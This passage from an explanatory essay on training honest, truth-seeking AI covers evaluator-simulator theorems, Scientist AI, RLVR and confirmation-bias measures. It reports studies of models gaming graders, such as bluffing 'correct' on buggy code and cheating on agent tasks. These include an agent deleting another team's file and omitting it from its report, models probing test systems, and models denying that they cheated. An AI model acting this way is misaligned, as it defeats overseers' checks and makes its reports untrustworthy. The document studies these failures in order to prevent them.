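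Random mistakes do less harm. Suppose the evaluator sees the sky but records it wrongly 10% of the time. The chance that "not sunny" earns the reward is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so the honest answer is still better.

The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any of the AIs that are robustly capable in the training situations over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

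1. Define two goals. One is to give the most probable answer, and the other is to match the evaluator.
2. In the training situations, the evaluator is always right, so exactly the same policies are best for both goals.
3. Outside training, there is at least one situation where the evaluator is wrong. There, the best policies for the two goals give different answers.
4. An AI that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore earns full marks in training. Since the training method is indifferent between AIs with full marks, it may produce this one.

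*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem for a general reader. Imperfect labels train a model to say what the questioner believes, and perfect labels reward that as much as telling the truth.

This proof relies mainly on the assumption of indifference. By the same reasoning, no finite set of correct sums could guarantee that a model had learned addition, because it might get all other sums wrong. We don't usually worry about such a model, because nothing would lead training to produce it. The theorem deserves more attention than the addition example because the unwanted alternative here is simple, useful and, in a language model, largely built already. That claim comes from the argument about imitation, however, not from the theorem.

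The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest model, but it is compatible with a method that produces one 99 times in 100, or once in 100. It covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, and it assumes that training does not favour any model over others that behave equally well.

### Whether training prefers honesty

Many models fit the same training data, but a training method tends to find some of them much more readily than others. This tendency is called the method's inductive bias. According to *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many optimistic researchers expect some method to produce models that generalise by honestly reporting their beliefs.

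This idea has some merit. To simulate a person's answer about the diamond, a model has to work out what the camera shows and then what a viewer would conclude from it. An honest reporter can skip the second step. The success of linear probes also suggests that translation can take few parameters, at least for simple facts. A probe that detects whether a statement is true in Llama-3.1-8B needs only about 4,096 parameters, compared with about eight billion in the model itself.

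But those probes transferred poorly to statements that took several steps to check, and evaluators are most likely to be wrong about complicated matters. Skipping the viewer also saves little for a language model, which has already learned to predict viewers. The comparison depends on how much *additional* machinery each strategy requires, and imitation training has already supplied much of the simulator's.

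We could learn more from experiments than from these arguments. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca to answer truthfully, but this hardly helped it on a separate set of misconceptions. The result is slightly discouraging, but Alpaca was a small early model, and the researchers knew all the answers. A closer test would use questions that the trainers get wrong but someone else can mark. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct, and is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. If the experimenters had planted the faults themselves, they could check whether the model reported them or called the code correct, as the engineer would.

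### Using what is inside the model

Since probes can often detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true, developers could also reward a model when its answers match its internal states. The theorem doesn't cover such methods, and Friedl and colleagues suggest them as a direction for research. But training could change the internal states as well as the answers. A model could earn the reward by changing its activations until the probe classified a convenient falsehood as true. This resembles what Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion", except that the model changes what the probe detects rather than what it believes.

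In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Many proposals relied on the prediction model's internal state. For each test, the center's researchers looked for a way a dishonest reporter could still pass.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
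|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the internal state | A human simulator gives the same answer whether or not someone has hacked the camera. | The simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and choose among the possibilities a person would consider. |
| Penalise sudden changes of answer | If a thief puts up a screen faster and faster, a viewer suddenly stops noticing it. | The internal state may change suddenly too, for instance if the model stores sentences and adds a "not". |
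| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain useful information. | The reporter could hide the information in its choice of words. |
| Limit how much of the internal state the reporter uses | Honest reporting and simulation draw on different parts of the state. | Predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes less of the state than finding out what is true. |

These counterexamples show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but they aren't evidence that real models would behave this way. Several depend on pessimistic assumptions, such as that simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly. The organisation's researchers thought that another proposal, which compresses the internal state before passing it to the reporter, would make dishonest reporting harder. They still rejected it as a full solution because they wanted a method that would work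 even in the worst case. Developers who only want to make dishonesty less likely can reasonably use a lower standard.

The hardest cases arise when the model and the user have different concepts. The Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Friedl and colleagues set this aside by assuming that both use the same variables. *Natural Latents (2025)* gives conditions under which a hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in another model of the same data. Roughly, the variable has to explain why different parts of the data are correlated, and it must be possible to infer the variable from each part alone. The temperature of a room nearly meets these conditions, because it explains why thermometers in different corners agree and can be read from any one of them. If a human concept meets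 the conditions, the AI's own variables contain the information needed to answer questions about it. Developers would still have to find that information and get the AI to report it.

### Scientist AI

These approaches mostly accept the kind of training that produces a good human simulator and try to get honesty out of the resulting model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change what the model predicts. He launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of Scientist AI, the design LawZero is developing. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both that paper and the impossibility theorem.

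The design treats most human text as evidence that somebody said something. Before training, software sorts the sources into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that can be true even if the claim in it is false. An example is a record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

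A predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement given all these records. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed x, the training procedure must include "x is true" as a hidden variable that might help explain the claim. Users later ask whether x is true rather than what people say about it.

A calculation shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose that ten people write independently about broken mirrors, and six state the superstition while four deny it. A text predictor learns to give the superstition a probability of 60%. Scientist AI would compare how likely this testimony is if the superstition is true and if it is false. Say that 90% of writers would state it if it were true, and that 60% would state it even if it were false, because superstitions spread. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

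(0.9/0.6)⁶ × (0.1/0.4)⁴ ≈ 0.044

The testimony therefore counts *against* the superstition by about 22 to 1, although most of the writers stated it.

The result depends heavily on what the predictor has learned about why people say things. If 60% of writers would state the superstition if it were true and 20% would if it were false, the same ten writers' statements would favour it by about 46 to 1. The predictor has to learn such rates from other subjects, where observations show who was right.

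The predictor might also learn the wrong hidden variable. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts about the world will usually best explain what people say, because one fact can explain many statements by different people in different languages. But "most people believe x" is also a single hidden fact, and it explains the same statements more directly. If the predictor used "x is true" to mean "most people believe x", users would again be consulting a human simulator.

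Bengio and colleagues reply that the rest of the data would count against this reading. A variable for truth also has to fit measurements, proofs and the logical consequences of other statements, and popular belief often doesn't fit them. This reply is good where many direct observations bear on the question. A predictor with enough laboratory records might have doubted that stress causes ulcers while every textbook still claimed it. The reply is weaker for subjects such as people's motives, where most of the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues think the predictor should be uncertain or decline to answer when its evidence doesn't determine the meaning well enough. They assume that factual explanations will dominate, and they present this as an assumption for experiments to test.

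Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. The theorem about evaluators doesn't transfer directly, because the reward isn't an evaluator's verdict. The more general problem remains, since the records may fit more than one meaning of "true". To deal with it, Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the ideal estimate can minimise on every question. The ideal estimate is the one that follows from the starting assumptions and all the records. A human simulator would fail to minimise the objective wherever its answers differed from that estimate, but somebody still has to construct the objective and train a network that comes close to minimising it.

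Their result about overconfidence has a similar structure. They prove that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be very confident where the ideal estimate is not. For example, it will rarely give a claim more than 95% probability when the ideal estimate is below 90%. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the ideal estimates on nearly all the questions users ask, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

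Much of the design also remains to be built. The 2026 paper states requirements for the software that sorts the records but gives no finished algorithm, and it supports its main assumptions about language and truth with arguments rather than experiments. The predictor is not meant to start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues think adapting one could provide useful evidence. In September, Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that Canada and Germany would give LawZero up to 300 million dollars to speed up the work. In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building the system.

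Scientist AI addresses part of the doubt about imitation. Its objective wouldn't reward the predictor for treating a popular falsehood as true, and evidence would regulate its estimates much as Shah and Velleman require of beliefs. However, honesty here means approximating the ideal estimate, not reporting whatever the network represents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain information it never puts into words, and that ELK is "not fully resolved".

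The remaining doubts are about what the model's hidden variables mean, rather than what it imitates, and about whether people have correctly labelled the records they mark as fact. Experiments can at least address the question of meaning. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor about the same claim in two forms, as a fact and as something people say. The two answers should differ widely on popular misconceptions. If they are close, the predictor has probably learned how popular a claim is instead of whether it is true.

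## Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

Scientist AI would replace imitation training, whereas the leading developers have kept it and added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks the model's answers, in the hope of rewarding correct answers rather than human-sounding ones. Imitation training rewards a model for predicting a common mistake, but RLVR gives no reward for the same mistake. Human judges can also reward an answer because it flatters their opinions or because they share its mistake, and using a program to mark answers avoids both problems.

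RLVR also lets the model try several paths to an answer and reinforces those that end in a correct result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of how later training changes a model's internal workings, contrasts this with fine-tuning on worked solutions, which ties the model to one given path. Velleman holds that a state counts as a belief only if something regulates it for truth, and he allows that training can supply this regulation. A reward for correct answers looks like a good candidate, provided that passing the check is the same as being right.

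### One step of training

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. One step goes as follows.

1. The model writes n answers to the same question q. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. The program gives each answer yᵢ a reward Rᵢ, for instance 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward to get each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.
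4. With π(y | q) as the probability that the model gives answer y, the algorithm moves the model's weights in the direction Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q). This makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

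Imitation training also moves the model's parameters along ∇ log π, but it uses text that people wrote and weights every text equally. GRPO uses text that the model wrote and weights each answer by its advantage, which is computed from the results of the check. Human text still matters, because imitation determined which answers the model was initially likely to try. The advantage applies to the whole answer, including the written reasoning, so a muddled derivation that happens to end in the right number gets the same reinforcement as a sound one.

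### What the mathematics manuscripts show

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The results came from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The announcement doesn't describe the model's training, but it is reasonable to infer that RLVR deserves the credit, because mathematics is one of the main subjects it is used for.

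The model could not have copied these results from anyone, so they are better evidence of discovery than those from the blicket detector experiment, where the researchers already knew the answer.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

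Lean checks proofs about as strictly as possible, but it confirms only the statement someone has written in Lean. The post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally allows zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of the faulty version but would accept the statement itself. A person has to check that the Lean statement means the same thing as the one in the paper.

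For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. Even in mathematics, people still have to check that the proof a program has verified is a proof of the intended theorem.

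### New abilities or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates abilities or only makes a model choose better among those it learned by imitation. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but also made them lose some solutions they had previously found occasionally.

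Two imaginary problems show how both can happen at once.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

GRPO makes a loss like the one on problem B quite likely. At a success rate of 2%, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 15% of the time. Most groups therefore provide no training signal for B, and meanwhile updates on other problems may remove the rare solution.

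One reply is that the measure is flawed, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also right, and found that RLVR then helped at every number of attempts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some that a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark outside the training set. A larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, which hid the gain in the total. Yue and colleagues' measurement can therefore be right even though the training does let a model solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

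The losses may also be less severe than they look. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, a number puzzle with several solutions, and found that training had changed probabilities 11 to 16 times as much for opening steps as for later ones. The models could still carry out the neglected solutions but no longer started them. Interventions aimed at the opening step recovered up to 38% of the range of solutions without making single attempts worse.

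The distinction between creating and selecting is also unclear for long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of getting a whole chain of steps right shrinks exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will solve it about once in 13. The model has only improved at skills it already had, but a problem that was out of reach in practice is now fairly easy.

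Some evidence does not fit this picture of sharpening. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. But a feature could also become linked to reasoning because the model has started using something it already represented.

The effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seems to depend heavily on how hard the problems are. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard RLVR gets no signal from problems the model never solves, where it most needs new ways of reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that RLVR mostly improves selection where the model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near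 the limit of its ability.

This dispute matters less for honesty than one might expect, because selecting among existing abilities could be enough to make a model aim at truth, if the training selects for truth. The narrowing matters more for truth-seeking, because a model that always starts the same way will do badly when that approach is wrong. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers treat keeping rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and finding new ones as separate goals, which a single reward for right answers does not distinguish.

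### When only one verdict has a check

Tests can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what RLVR does in such cases. A model reads a short program and calls it correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails. This input is a certificate, meaning evidence that a checker can confirm. The rewards are as follows.

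| The model's answer | If the program has a bug | If the program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | b | b |
| "Buggy", with an input | r if the program fails on that input, otherwise 0 | 0 |

In one of the paper's examples, a function should compute a term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d, but the buggy version uses n − 2. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the buggy version returns 7 instead of 9, so giving this input earns r. Calling the program correct is a bluff that earns b every time.

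Suppose that k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, and the rest are honest attempts that produce a valid certificate with probability p. An attempt earns pr on average, so the group's average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

A(bluff) = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

A(attempt) = k/n × (pr − b)

Whatever the mix of answers, training favours bluffing if b is larger than pr. If pr is larger than b, training favours honest attempts, so honesty should survive. In one of the experiments, p was 0.77 before this training began. With an illustrative b of 0.5, the two are equal when r is about 0.65, so a small change in r around that value reverses the direction of training.

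| r | Average pay for an attempt, pr | pr/b | What the training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.462 | 0.92 | Bluffs |
| 0.7 | 0.539 | 1.08 | Honest attempts |

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models and on logic puzzles written in the language Datalog, where the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. To measure honesty, they took cases where the honest verdict can be checked, such as buggy programs, and calculated the share in which the model gave that verdict. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with a share of 20% or less. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, but most runs with pr/b well below 1 did.

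The rule also covers the penalties for errors that Kalai and colleagues recommend, where "I don't know" is the answer with a guaranteed score. For a model that got 70% of school mathematics problems right, the threshold is about 2.3 points per error. If a developer set the penalty much higher during training, the model might learn to say "I don't know" even when it knows the answer.

### The race between bluffs and better attempts

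Some runs just below the threshold ended with an honest model, because training also improves the attempts. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that gave any attempt a reward of r with probability p, whether or not its certificate was valid. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded the model for producing better certificates.

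On the easier Datalog puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted pr/b above 1 before the attempts died out. All four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the nine runs with the checker survived, and none of the lottery runs did.

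The paper's title refers to this race. On these puzzles, chance partly decides the outcome within a narrow band, from about 0.92 to 0.95, so setting r at 0.6 in the example above would usually, but perhaps not always, lead to bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov also built a mathematical model of the race and recorded its prediction for harder puzzles before running them. The model gave each of three runs with the checker a 4% to 13% chance of recovering in time, and none did.

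Even above the threshold, honesty often fell before it rose. The word "correct" is a bluff on a buggy program but the right answer on a sound one. As the model learns to say "correct" about sound programs, it becomes more likely to say it about buggy ones too. A training step therefore raises honesty only when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where κ measures the pull from the sound programs, and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong at first and fades once the model has settled on the right answer for sound programs. With pr/b at 1.07 or 1.25 on the easier Datalog puzzles, honesty dipped from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%. On code the dip went nearly to zero, and the models were still recovering when training stopped.

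Removing the sound programs eliminated the dip but caused a worse problem. In one run on buggy programs alone, the model soon called 92% of them buggy. By step 30 it also called every sound program buggy, though it had judged 80% of them correctly before.

Rewarding "buggy" too heavily has a similar effect. For both code models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated a ceiling for pr/b of about 2.2, above which the models should start calling sound programs buggy too. At a ratio of 2, the models still called nearly 80% of sound programs correct, but at 3 they ended at 45% and 52%. Developers therefore can't make a model honest simply by increasing the reward for exposing bugs, because above the ceiling a larger reward leads it to call sound programs buggy.

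Starting with a generous reward and cutting it later worked better. On the harder puzzles, models first rewarded only for valid certificates stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where others fell to between 4% and 15%. When both verdicts can have a certificate, as in Datalog, developers can avoid the problem by never rewarding an unproved claim. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded such claims on purpose, to imitate the case of code.

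These models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for no more than 200 steps, and many of the results come from single runs. The exact thresholds may not apply to large models. But the derivation is simple, so developers should expect some version of the problem wherever they reward claims they can't check.

### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that calls a buggy program correct is being untruthful, but it is dishonest only if it represents the program as buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a probe on the easier Datalog puzzles. They trained the probe before the reinforcement learning and applied it, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion did not, the probe scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time.

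The collapse had still raised the probe's scores for conclusions that didn't follow. With its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55% to 98% of them as following, in line with the models' answers after the collapse. The models still represented the difference between conclusions that followed and those that didn't, but the scores for both had shifted.

This is some of the best evidence of a gap between what a model represents and the answers it gives. The puzzles came in pairs that differed by a single term in one rule, so the probe couldn't rely on superficial features such as length. The models gave nearly the same verdict to every puzzle, so the probe wasn't just detecting their answers. It may still have picked up small differences in how strongly a model favoured that verdict, as Yu and colleagues' proposal about likely answers would suggest. But those differences would have to come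 from some trace in the model of whether the conclusion follows.

Evans and colleagues worried that training could produce "strategic delusion", in which a model comes to believe a convenient falsehood. In these experiments, training mostly changed what the models reported and left the underlying distinction in place. Developers who noticed the bluffing might therefore be able to recover what the model had stopped reporting.

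### Skill, passing the check, and concern for truth

RLVR could leave a model with at least three traits. It might become reliable on the kinds of task that programs check, without changing more broadly. It might learn to pursue whatever passes the check. Or it might come to care, in some functional sense, whether its answers are true. All three lead to right answers when the check is sound, so researchers can only tell them apart in other situations.

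| Situation | Reliability on checked tasks | Pursuit of the check | Concern for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check accepts an easy wrong answer | It mostly does the task as usual. | It gives the easy answer. | It does the task, and reports the flaw if it notices it. |
| The check rejects the right answer | It gives the right answer. | It gives the answer that the check wants. | It gives the right answer and explains the conflict. |
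| Someone asks how it got its result | No clear prediction. | It says whatever keeps the credit. | It describes any shortcut it took. |

Researchers have mostly studied checks that accept something easier than the real task. Exploiting such a check is called reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site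 InternetUA.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates above 50% are hard to explain if the models only learned to be reliable on checked tasks, but they fit well with models that try to pass the check. The low rates show that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always lead to this, since the developers of all these models very probably use it. But a low rate doesn't show that a model cares about truth. A developer can train a model not to cheat, and the model may then avoid the kinds of cheating that the training covered. Some of the cheating also has little to do with truth. For example, deleting another team's file is mainly careless or harmful,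 and the dishonest part is leaving the deletion out of the report.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate at which models took the shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. A closely related DeepSeek model whose training did not emphasize reinforcement learning took them much less often. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can encourage cheating, although the two models also differed in other ways.

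How a model responds to instructions is also informative. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. Forbidding cheating, listing the banned methods and warning that cheaters would fail reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the system that ran the test. A model that cared whether it had really solved the exercise would have had little reason to look for another shortcut. (The exercises do reward finding unexpected ways into a system, so they may bring out more of this than other work would.)

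A model can cheat without being insincere. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It also cites a finding that 72% of the episodes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* included a written rationale, which suggests that models often present an exploit as a legitimate solution. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is therefore a better test of honesty than counting exploits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked five leading models this after cyber tasks. All five had cheated, and most would not admit it.

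Another approach is to change what a model believes about its grader. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI used invented documents to teach a model what its grader and some other authority, such as its users or the law, each favoured. They did this at several points during RLVR and tracked whom the model preferred to please. If a model is trying to pass the check, it should do what it believes the grader likes. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. So whether a model seeks the grader's approval probably depends on how developers train it, or on the model they start with.

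None of these tests isolates a concern for truth. To do that, researchers would have to give a model a check that rejects the right answer, then see whether the model keeps its answer and explains the conflict. Comparing each model's behaviour across different settings would also help. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test, yet it had a hallucination rate of 59% on Artificial Analysis's factual questions. Unless it believed most of those wrong answers, whatever limits its cheating doesn't also stop it from guessing.

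## Truth-seeking on questions with no checker

Many questions have answers that no program can check. In 1543, for example, nobody could quickly check whether the Earth moves around the Sun. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme in AI safety, uses this case to distinguish honesty from truth-seeking. It describes a hypothetical language model, LatGPT, trained on a vast amount of church text. A user asks LatGPT in Latin whether Copernicus is right, and it could respond in three ways.

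| | LatGPT's private reasoning | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Dishonest** | Copernicus is probably right, but the user is a clergyman and would be angry. | The theory is false. |
| **Honest, not truth-seeking** | The theory contradicts the Pope, so it is false. | The theory is false. |
| **Honest and truth-seeking** | Observations are a better guide than the Pope. The theory explains past ones better, but can it predict new ones? | The theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts. |

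A perfect lie detector would catch the dishonest model but not the deferential one, which says what it believes. The deferential model's fault is that it never compared the church's view with the observations.

The study defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it absorbed in training. This definition doesn't specify when a model should do so. A model that challenged everything would reject many truths, and telling it to change its mind only towards the truth doesn't help when nobody knows the truth. In 1543, for example, Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions about as well as the old one did, so a careful inquirer could reasonably have stayed unsure. The researchers therefore listed seven ways of failing to seek the truth and looked for a measure of each. The best-developed measure is for confirmation bias.

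### Predicting a change of mind

Suppose you think a bill has a 60% chance of passing, and you are about to read a news report on it. If you expected the report to raise your estimate to 70% on average, you would already have reason to believe 70%. A rational reasoner's expected change of mind is therefore always zero:

E[b_after − b_before | b_before = p] = 0, for every p

This is the martingale property. It follows from the rules of probability, because averaging P(H | e) over every possible piece of evidence e, weighted by how likely each is, gives P(H). The expected change must be zero, but a rise can still be more likely than a fall. Someone who is 90% sure can expect an 80% chance of rising to 97%, as long as they also expect a 20% chance of falling to 62%.

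He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They fit a straight line to a model's changes of mind across many questions,

b_after − b_before = M × b_before + c + error

and call the slope M the Martingale Score. If M is positive, the model tends to raise estimates that started high and lower those that started low. Here is an invented example with four questions.

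| Belief before reasoning | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is zero. Multiplying each change by the starting belief minus 0.5 and adding the results gives 0.044. Dividing that by the sum of the squared differences (0.20) gives an M of 0.22, even though one of the four beliefs moved towards the middle. With so few questions, this result could easily be chance, so the researchers used more than 100 in each test.

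They tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference had accepted a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The table gives scores for step-by-step reasoning with no special instructions.

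| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these except GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero. Across all the prompts the researchers tried, 51 of 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Telling a model to consider that it might be wrong barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate between two copies of a model worked better on forecasts, where no score was distinguishable from zero, but most of the paper-review scores were higher with debate than without.

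Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so even small scores can compound over many steps. Suppose M stays at 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 doesn't move on average. Each step then increases a belief's distance from 0.5 by 10%, and a belief of 0.6 reaches about 0.76 after ten steps. If the evidence supported only 0.6, the expected Brier penalty rises from 0.24 to about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

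The models' forecasts followed a similar pattern. When the models reasoned step by step, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

### What a positive score can mean

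The martingale property concerns a reasoner's own expectations. On real questions, a positive score can also come from underconfident initial estimates. If a model starts at 60% on things that happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise those estimates, and the score will be positive without any bias. For forecasts, the Brier results count against this explanation, because justified changes would have made the models more accurate. No comparable evidence rules it out for opinions, where the scores were highest on average.

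It is also not entirely clear whose belief the score measures. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer after reading each step, so a model could get a high score by writing one-sidedly. Two people who rated about 20 questions each agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were judging the same text, so one-sided writing could have swayed them too.

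We might expect imitation training to produce one-sided writing. People often write out their reasoning after reaching a conclusion, in order to defend it, and a model that learned to reason from such text could pick up the habit. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, fits this explanation. It had a significantly lower tendency to entrench its beliefs once the researchers accounted for the type of question, prompt and reasoning method, and its changes of mind more often moved towards the truth. But R1 is only one model, two others had lower entrenchment scores on forecasts without special instructions, and all six are now old.

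A low score isn't enough to show truth-seeking either. A model whose answer never changes scores exactly zero, so LatGPT could pass this test by repeating the Pope's view throughout.

### Seven failures and six measures

The fellowship study found workable measures for six of its seven failures.

| Failure | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
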